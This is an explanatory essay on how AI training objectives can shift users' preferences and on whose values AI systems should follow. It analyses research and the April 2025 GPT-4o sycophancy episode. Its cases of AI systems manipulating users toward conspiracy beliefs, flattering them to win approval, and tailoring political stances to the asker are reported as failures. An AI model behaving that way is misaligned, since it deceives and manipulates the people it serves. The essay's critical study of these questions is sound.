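If Bob starts by disliking conspiracy theories, systems trained on real-time or final reward turn him into a believer. Systems trained on five of the other objectives don't, and the result under privileged reward depends on which preferences the developer chose. But if Bob starts as a believer, systems trained on initial or myopic reward keep showing him conspiracy theories. An objective can therefore look safe in a test only because the person started with preferences most of us would approve of.

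Extrapolated volition is an example of a privileged reward. Pettigrew's weighted average of past, present and future selves would combine several rows of the table.

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for "unambiguous desirability". The system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could reach. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that can't be improved according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another. This would let the council's chatbot remind Carla when her bus leaves, if she would be happy with that whatever she came to believe. It wouldn't let the chatbot show Bob conspiracy theories, because that is worse than doing nothing according to his original preferences.

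The rule gives a veto to every set of preferences the system could produce. A chatbot that could talk someone into disliking almost anything would be allowed to do almost nothing. That may be reasonable for a very persuasive chatbot, but it also means that one strange state of mind the chatbot could produce could block ordinary help.

These small invented examples show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often a real system would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the developer knows how people's preferences will change. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing an objective is difficult even with that knowledge.

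### Why shorter planning is only a partial remedy

In Bob's case, the system benefits from influencing him only if it plans far enough ahead. It loses 100 at the first step by showing him the content and gains 100 at each later step. With a planning horizon of one step, the system does better by doing nothing. With two steps the options tie, and with three or more influence does better. More generally, if the system loses *C* at the first step and gains *g* at each later one, it benefits from influence over a horizon of *H* steps when *g*(*H* − 1) is greater than *C*. A shorter horizon also rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to achieve.

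But a longer horizon can also discourage clickbait. Suppose a misleading headline scores 10 today but disappoints the reader, who then gives every later article a 2, while honest headlines score 6 each time. Clickbait scores higher over one step, 10 to 6, but lower over three, 14 to 18. A system optimized only for the next click has no incentive to avoid disappointing the reader. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

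The developer therefore can't pick a horizon that is safe for every kind of influence. The horizon can also be longer than the developer thinks. A chatbot may maximise only the rating of its next answer, but if the developer retrains it every month, last month's answers will have influenced the people who rate this month's. Answers that made users easier to please can then spread through retraining, even though no single version optimised for later ratings.

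### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is the best-documented result of training AI systems to win approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

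OpenAI said in May that the update had combined several changes, including an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest answer gets 5 from the main reward model and 2 from users, while a flattering one gets 4 and 5. If users' approval has a weight of *w* and the main reward model has a weight of 1 − *w*, the honest answer scores 5 − 3*w* and the flattering one 4 + *w*. The flattering answer therefore scores higher when *w* is above 0.25, even though the main reward model rates the honest one higher.

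OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific sycophancy test in its launch process and went ahead. The trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new training signal, it mostly measured whether users were pleased.

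Carroll and colleagues' final reward fits this kind of training quite well. The user rates an answer after reading it, so anything in the answer that wins them over raises the rating, whether it explains the facts or praises their judgement. But the episode isn't evidence that GPT-4o had learned to change what people want over many conversations, because flattery can earn a thumbs-up without changing the user's preferences. Flattery probably also makes people more confident in views they already hold, in which case their later ratings will partly reflect that confidence.

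### Proposals to govern how preferences change

Since almost any useful system will influence people somewhat, some researchers now propose limits on the influence instead of trying to remove it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They would let a system pursue a person's well-being within five constraints:

- It should not put people's short-term wants into lasting conflict with their longer-term goals and values.
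- People should be reasonably satisfied with the whole process when they look back on it.
- It should not move people's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open.

None of the constraints is enough alone. Bob's case would easily satisfy the second, because as a believer he looks back with pleasure on how he became one. Final reward has the same weakness. The fourth would protect him if the conspiracy theories are false, but it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that slowly persuaded Carla that quiet streets are lifeless, because that changes her values and not her factual beliefs. Only the limit on the amount of influence would clearly restrict such a chatbot. It would restrict a good teacher just as much, unless the developer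 used a human teacher as the standard of comparison, as Kanwal and Tran suggest for education.

Their measure of influence can also be zero when a system changes someone's preferences, because it compares only the person's expected preferences with and without the system. If a chatbot is equally likely to move Carla three points towards the road charge or three points away from it, her expected preference doesn't change, so the measured influence is zero. A system could split a town into two hostile groups and stay within the limit on its influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition avoids this by comparing how likely each outcome is, not just the average.

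Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences, how much influence to allow and what to compare it with, and they say these choices involve value judgements. They haven't tested the framework on people or built a system that follows it. For now, the framework is more useful as a list of decisions a developer should make openly than as a training method.

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind are more worried about systems that hold people's values back. They model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. At each step, a user's values move a fraction *α* of the way towards the assistant's picture of those values, and a fraction *w* towards the values that best suit current conditions. The assistant's picture moves a fraction *λ* towards the user's actual values. The full model adds the influence of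 neighbours and some random change.

Suppose *w* is 0.1 and conditions suddenly change. Without an assistant, a user's values move 65% of the way to the new best point in ten steps. With an assistant that has *α* = 0.4 and updates slowly (*λ* = 0.02), they move 22% of the way. If the assistant updates quickly (*λ* = 0.5), they move 45%. Even a fast-learning assistant slows the change, because it always reflects the values the user had a little earlier.

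Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people's values change, partly because they assume that some set of values suits current conditions best, so moving towards it is an improvement. If current conditions include a well-funded campaign by the car park owner, an assistant that holds Carla back for a few weeks may help her. An adaptive assistant also can't tell whether it is following a change the user made or one it caused.

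### Checks a developer can run

None of these proposals gives the developer a safe objective to adopt, but several of the studies suggest tests that could find problems early:

- Ask the same annotators some of the same questions on another day, with the options in a different order. The rate at which they change their answers limits how well a reward model can predict them.
- Ask annotators how confident they are, and have them state what they are looking for before they choose. Wu suggests both, although that study didn't test whether they help.
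- Track the reward model's leads as well as its accuracy, and check whether it simply prefers longer answers. Wu found that this preference grew as the labels got worse.
- If a language model does the judging, change the named supporter, the political vocabulary and the stated views of the user while keeping the content the same. Run each test with and without a request for reasons.
- Train trial versions on ratings from different groups of users, and see how far their answers diverge. If they diverge a lot, balance the groups before training the released version.
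- Test for sycophancy directly, for example by presenting the same bad plan as the user's own and as a stranger's, and make passing a condition of release.
- Look at what users wanted before they had used the system as well as what they want now. Where the two disagree, find out why before training on the later answers.

The most direct way to check whether a system changes its users' views is to run an experiment on them. The developer can randomly assign some users to a version without the suspected feature, then ask both groups about their views at the start and again months later to see whether any influence lasts.

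Such an experiment would need about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as the 0.034 standard deviations in Kalla's study, or somewhat fewer if the analysis used participants' earlier answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run that test easily, but the council's developer might not find enough residents.

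## Deciding whose values an AI system should serve

Suppose the developer of the council's chatbot has run all these checks and found no serious fault. Bilal then asks the chatbot whether he should vote for the bus levy. It could argue for the side he already favours, set out both sides, or refuse to discuss the vote. Residents will disagree about which response is best. More reliable ratings won't settle that disagreement, because the developer still has to decide whose ratings count.

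The candidates are the user, the annotators who rate answers, a representative sample of the public, the developer and the state. A developer can also adopt principles that somebody can justify without appealing to what people currently want. Three questions help to compare these sources of values:

- Who can shape the source, and at what cost?
- What claim does it have to authority?
- How would anyone notice its mistakes and reverse them?

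### Why data can't make the choice

Some researchers have hoped to avoid choosing whose values an AI system should serve by letting it infer values from what people do. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, objected that this still requires a choice. Someone has to pick the moral expert the system imitates or, if it learns from everyone's behaviour, decide whether to include people who are plainly unethical.

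Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, also doubted that engineers can build a system first and load whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a total score, which fits utilitarianism fairly well. It is harder to make such a system respect rights, which rule out certain acts however much good they would do. A developer may therefore favour some values just by choosing a training method.

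Collecting more data doesn't help if the people who supply it are unrepresentative. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, list sampling problems that persist however large the sample. Suppose 60% of residents drive, but 80% of the people who rate the chatbot do. If 70% of drivers and 30% of non-drivers prefer an answer that criticises the road charge, then 54% of residents prefer it. The developer will estimate about 62% from the ratings, whether it collects ten thousand of them or a million.

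### The individual user

A user has a good claim to direct an assistant that works for him. But Gabriel distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow, and they can lead to different answers. Suppose Bilal asks for the fastest way into town:

- **Instructions:** The chatbot gives him the fastest route, even if he would have to break the speed limit.
- **Intentions:** It gives him the fastest legal route, which is what he meant.
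- **Revealed preferences:** It gives him a driving route, because he has always driven.
- **Informed preferences:** It recommends the bus, which he would choose if he knew about today's roadworks.
- **Interests:** It suggests cycling, because he needs the exercise.
- **Values:** It avoids sending him past a school at closing time, because his community thinks drivers shouldn't endanger children.

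Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles, because these can let an AI follow a user's directions within limits. Bilal can then decide how he travels as long as he doesn't endanger the children or harm anyone else, and he isn't entitled to the chatbot's help in deceiving other voters.

Anyone who can reach Bilal can shape what he asks for, and the assistant may talk to him more often than any campaigner does. He also can't easily notice when it goes wrong, because he sees only his own conversations. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) shows how much conversations can differ between users. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with AI systems from six developers. The invented users differed only in the political identity they revealed in small talk before asking a question.

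On abortion, OpenAI's system sided with whoever was asking, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude stated a position to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never to anyone else. Grok accommodated only conservatives. All six systems went along with users' views about pineapple on pizza, so the ones that held back on abortion could agree with users. When a system agrees with a user, she can't tell whether it would also have agreed with someone who held the opposite view.

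### Paid annotators

Annotators have a weaker claim to authority because the developer selects, pays and instructs them, and can shape their ratings by rewriting the instructions. If annotators mostly judge answers against a given standard, as Tan and colleagues argue, their ratings are evidence of how that standard applies, but the annotators have no special right to set it.

Annotators' judgements are poor evidence about a harm that few of them recognise. Tan and colleagues give the example of discriminatory language that annotators don't notice. Suppose panels of five judge each answer by majority, and only 10% of annotators would recognise a particular insult. A panel will flag it less than 1% of the time, and a larger panel will flag it even less often. If the developer recruits from the group the insult targets, and 90% of them recognise it, a panel of five will flag it 99% of the time.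 Tan and colleagues therefore suggest choosing annotators whom the harm would affect most. Somebody then has to decide who those people are, and that decision can change the result.

The choice of answers to compare can also change which one wins. Tan and colleagues cite a finding that standard training on many people's ratings is equivalent to a Borda count, which gives an answer one point for every alternative an annotator ranks below it. Suppose three annotators prefer answer A to answer B and two prefer B to A, so A wins three points to two. The developer then adds C, a slightly worse version of B. The first three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A now gets six points and B gets seven, so B wins even though no annotator has changed their mind about A and B.

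A developer can find some mistakes by checking ratings against the written standard. This won't reveal whether the standard itself is right.

### A representative public

Two companies have asked samples of the public to help decide what standard AI systems should follow. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI system and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. Anthropic turned the proposals that had support across the groups into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

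About half the ideas in this constitution matched those in the company's own. A research model that Anthropic trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's version, and did about as well at language and maths. But the exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

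OpenAI tried a different method for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise, for which OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI also had a model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

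People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and the company decided which to adopt after an internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary report, OpenAI clarified its rule on political content, but refused to allow tailored political content and postponed a decision on erotica, although participants had supported allowing both.

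OpenAI later reused the prompts in a study called CoVal and asked participants for the reasons behind their choices. Participants rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. But nobody else saw or rated the criteria a participant added, so the study can't show whether those criteria had wider support.

#### What the public could decide

The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the model that applied the Model Spec had already been trained on human preference data. The model may have agreed with participants because of that training, even where the Spec was vague. OpenAI also chose the prompts and used AI models to write the answers.

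An outsider would struggle to sway a random sample, because nobody knows in advance whom the organisers will invite, so the outsider would have to campaign among the whole public. The organisers can influence the result much more easily by choosing what to ask, as they can in a deliberative poll.

A fair sample of the people an AI system affects has a better claim than annotators to speak for them. In OpenAI's exercise, participants had to be able to read English, which excluded many of those people. OpenAI consulted the participants but kept the final decision, and it says it is less likely to adopt changes to the rules that have the most authority over its models.

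A second panel could catch mistakes by reviewing what the organisers did with the first panel's answers. OpenAI didn't ask its participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

### The developer

For now, developers make most of these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. It contains some hard rules that nobody outside the company can override, and defaults that apply unless a user or business customer asks for something else.

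OpenAI says it doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. That would make the company a judge of morality on a very large scale. Default rules reduce this problem because users can change them. But OpenAI still decides which rules are defaults, and many users will never change them.

A developer has some claim to decide what it sells, because it knows how its system works, it can be liable for harm, and its customers can go elsewhere. This claim is weaker when there are few competitors, or when the system affects people who never chose to use it. Tan and colleagues also doubt that any developer could serve everyone impartially, because developers have to raise money and obey the laws of their own countries. They would expect a "tyranny of creator values" if a single company built a system to satisfy all of humanity's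 preferences.

Publishing a standard helps outsiders notice mistakes, because they can tell whether a model's behaviour follows the company's policy. But they also need a good test. Timoneda compared two versions of xAI's Grok and found that the newer one had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion while still accommodating conservatives. Its average position had stayed flat, so an audit that measured only the average would have missed the change.

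Even an auditor who finds such a change can't make the developer reverse it, and Timoneda notes that nobody outside the companies currently checks the political content of such changes.

### The state

Gabriel doesn't think democratic elections settle whose values an AI system should serve, even though they let citizens choose and remove their government. He argues that governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to decide how people use AI there, and that oppressive practices may need limits even when most of a society supports them.

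The United States government set its own standard in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency cancelled a contract because a model failed to comply, the supplier could have to pay the cost of removing it. Suppliers could meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as their instructions to the model. The order didn't regulate the models that companies sell to the public.

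A government is entitled to set conditions for what it buys, and few people would object to truth or neutrality in general, but the words are hard to apply. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as a leading example of the ideology it was meant to keep out, so its definition of neutrality favoured one side of a political dispute. Suppose a model tells an official that the bus depot's promotion rule is unfair to women. One administration could call this accurate, and the next could call it ideological. A later government could also keep the order's wording but replace the example with one of its opponents' favourite causes.

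Parties can shape the state's standard by winning elections, which is expensive, and companies can lobby the officials who write the detailed rules, which is usually much cheaper. Elections, courts and the press can expose mistakes, and a new president can revoke an executive order quickly. But elections work as a check only if voters can learn about the government from sources it doesn't control. Rules for the chatbots that voters use would therefore be more dangerous than rules for the ones that officials use. However, rules for officials' chatbots could also affect voters' chatbots if companies found it cheaper to sell everyone the version that the government wanted.

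### Standards defended by reasons

Each source so far depends on what some group of people happens to want or believe. A developer could instead look for standards with good reasons behind them. Gabriel warns against trying to find the one true moral theory and build it into AI. Even if somebody found it, reasonable people would still disagree with it, so the developer would be imposing it on them. He looks instead for fair ways to choose principles and considers three.

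The first is to find an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people accept for different reasons. Human rights are his main example. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights promote welfare. But the most widely accepted rights, such as protection from violence, give little guidance about what a chatbot should tell Bilal.

Agreement on general words can also hide disagreement about their meaning. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but large differences in how people interpreted them. Companies had written more of the guidelines than any other group, and Africa and South America were among the regions with little representation.

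The second way uses the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". People imagine choosing principles without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. A resident who didn't know whether she was Carla or the car park owner would have good reason to ban covert persuasion. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe, and perhaps to remain under human control and to benefit the worst-off most.

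The third way is to combine everyone's views with an aggregation rule, which brings back the problem of shaped preferences. An overlapping consensus can have the same problem, because influence can also produce agreement. The veil of ignorance relies less on people's current views, but someone still has to work out what people behind it would choose.

#### Norms for a system's role

Tan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with norms that suit its social role. A good assistant, for example, doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. It helps her make hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to help her harm others.

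An AI system's norms should depend on its role. The council's chatbot is an information service, so it should give Bilal both sides of the argument over the levy. A political party's chatbot can argue for one side if it does so openly. The people a system affects would negotiate its norms. This is more promising than asking them to agree on the levy itself, because supporters and opponents can both want an information service they can trust.

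But negotiation favours people with bargaining power, and ideas about roles have also been shaped by history. For example, people once expected a good secretary to put up with a great deal from her employer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive, so they want agreements that are fair and that no affected person could reasonably reject.

If people can't agree, one proposal is to use norms that they would agree to in suitable conditions, and another is to let each group run its own system when this does little harm to others. Separate systems would work for the tone of a chatbot's answers, but not for deciding whether a chatbot may spread false claims before a vote, because the result of the vote affects everyone.

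#### Fixing standards in advance

Rodemann and colleagues want developers to state their standards openly and in advance, instead of inferring them from observed behaviour. One of their examples is transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. People generally accept this rule but often break it when they face many options. A system that copies their choices will repeat these lapses, but one that applies the rule can help people avoid them.

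They also cite an experiment with two methods of generating text from the same language model. The first method scored higher on resemblance to human writing, by 87 to 83. The second scored higher, by 90 to 82, on a measure of coherence and variety that researchers had defined in advance. Human judges preferred the second method, by 66% to 34% for coherence and by 59% to 41% for fluency.

This shows that imitating people doesn't always give them what they want. But the evidence that the predefined score was better came from people's observed preferences, so it doesn't show that a developer can do without those preferences. A rule like transitivity also doesn't determine what anyone should want, since a person who always prefers the cruellest option satisfies it. The argument therefore supports publishing standards and then testing them on people more than it supports any particular set of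 values. Rodemann and colleagues themselves support correcting a model after release when people see it behaving badly.

#### Richer models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues blame part of the problem on how developers record values. A ranking of options doesn't reveal whether someone chose an option out of conviction, addiction or social pressure. Written principles can be too vague to apply. The paper's example is "The AI should be fun", from Collective Constitutional AI. When asked for their values, people may also reply with political slogans.

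Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models, which limit what counts as a value without dictating which values people should hold. A model might require a value to be part of living well, which would exclude wealth if a person wants it only as a means to something else. It might also record when a person sees one value as an improvement on another, for example because it accounts for something she had overlooked.

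One method uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The questions are about what people would pay attention to in making such a choice well. People on both sides might say that she should have time to think and somebody she trusts to talk to. If they were asked which outcome they preferred, they would split into two camps, and if they were asked for their principles, many would say "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

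The method might reveal that Ewa cares about doing skilled work, even though she says driving is dull. But an interviewer can lead people towards an answer, and whoever designs the model decides which answers count as values and which count as slogans. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

They also point out that even if a company records users' values better, it may replace them with its own targets. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection can become a target for daily users and then a target for revenue. They call for "full-stack" alignment, which would change such institutions along with the AI systems.

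### The candidates compared

| Source of values | Who can shape it | Claim to authority | How mistakes come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Anyone who reaches the user, including the assistant | Strong over the user's own life, weak over other people's | The user sees only some of the results |
| Annotators | The developer, by selecting and instructing them | They supply evidence of how a standard applies | The developer checks ratings against the standard |
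| Representative public | Organisers cheaply, outsiders only through a wide campaign | It can speak for the people affected if the sample is fair | A new panel reviews the result |
| Developer | Owners, investors, large customers and governments | It is responsible for its product | Outsiders audit the system, but the developer decides whether to change it |
| State | Whoever wins elections or lobbies officials | Citizens can remove the government | Courts, voters and the press object, if they have independent information |
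| Reasoned standards | The few people who draft and interpret them | People affected can examine the reasons | People raise objections and hard cases, often slowly |

These sources can also influence one another. A government can pressure a developer, who instructs the annotators, whose ratings train the assistant that talks to users. Some of those users may later sit on the public panel. If all these groups then approve the same rule, their agreement may reflect the original pressure.

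### Whether shaped preferences justify someone else's rule

Evidence that parties, media and chatbots shape the public's preferences doesn't by itself justify developers or officials in putting their own values first. If influence deprives preferences of authority, theirs lack it too, because developers pick up values from their colleagues and investors, and officials from their parties and donors. Someone who wants to exempt them has to show that they formed their values under better conditions, or that they know something relevant that the public doesn't.

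They also have an interest in accepting the argument, because it gives them power. We should be especially careful when the person who declares the public's preferences unreliable would also choose what replaces them, as when an official discounts her opponents' votes.

Moving the decision to fewer people can also make it cheaper to influence. Suppose 20,000 residents vote on the road charge and 53% oppose it. Someone who wants the charge has to persuade about 600 opponents. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, which would put the total at roughly $29,000 to $45,000. If a committee of five officials decides instead, that person needs only three votes. Influencing the committee is cheaper unless each vote costs more than about $10,000 to $15,000. Strict rules on gifts and donations might raise the cost that high, but this isn't guaranteed.

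#### The reply from reasons

The origin of a standard doesn't determine whether it is a good one. Suppose the council's developer forbids its chatbot to lie only to avoid lawsuits. There is still a good reason for the rule, because residents can't make their own decisions if the chatbot misinforms them. Rejecting the rule because of the developer's motives would repeat the mistake of rejecting preferences just because something caused them.

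This reply justifies the rule but gives the developer no wider authority. Anyone could have proposed the rule for the same reason, and it limits the developer as much as anyone else.

One way to test such a rule is to ask whether people would still accept it if their opponents ran the chatbot. A ban on covert persuasion passes, because it protects residents from both the car park owner and the bus company. A rule that the chatbot should promote the levy because buses are good fails the test, since the levy's supporters wouldn't accept a rule that it should promote driving.

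OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content is a harder case. Participants supported such content, but they judged one answer at a time. The company's internal review also considered whether permissive rules could enable mass manipulation, which participants couldn't see from a single answer. This is a better reason for overruling them than a claim that somebody had shaped their preferences, because outsiders can examine it. But OpenAI itself judged how strong the reason was. Its case would be stronger if a new panel agreed after hearing the reason and the best objections to it.

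A sceptic can reply that influence also shapes what people accept as a good reason. The depot manager may once have found many people who thought there were good reasons to keep women from driving buses. This is a serious problem for any standard that people treat as final. The best protection is to ask the people a standard disadvantages, such as Ewa, and to make it possible to change the standard when they have a good objection. The sceptic also relies on reasons, so they can't show that all reasons are worthless.

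Reasons also don't settle every question. They can rule out lying about the road charge, but they may not determine how much a quiet town centre is worth compared with cheaper driving. The residents' preferences on that question should still count for more than the developer's, even if campaigns have shaped them, because the residents will pay the charge and live with the traffic.

The council could therefore divide the decisions. It could publish a few fixed rules, such as no lying and no covert persuasion, and have annotators check that the chatbot follows them. Each user could choose the tone and length of the answers. A random panel of residents could decide contested matters, such as whether the chatbot should discuss an upcoming vote. The council and its developer would still be tempted to keep an inconvenient question from the panel by calling it a matter of safety. The panel should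 therefore be able to appeal that decision to someone who works for neither the council nor the developer.
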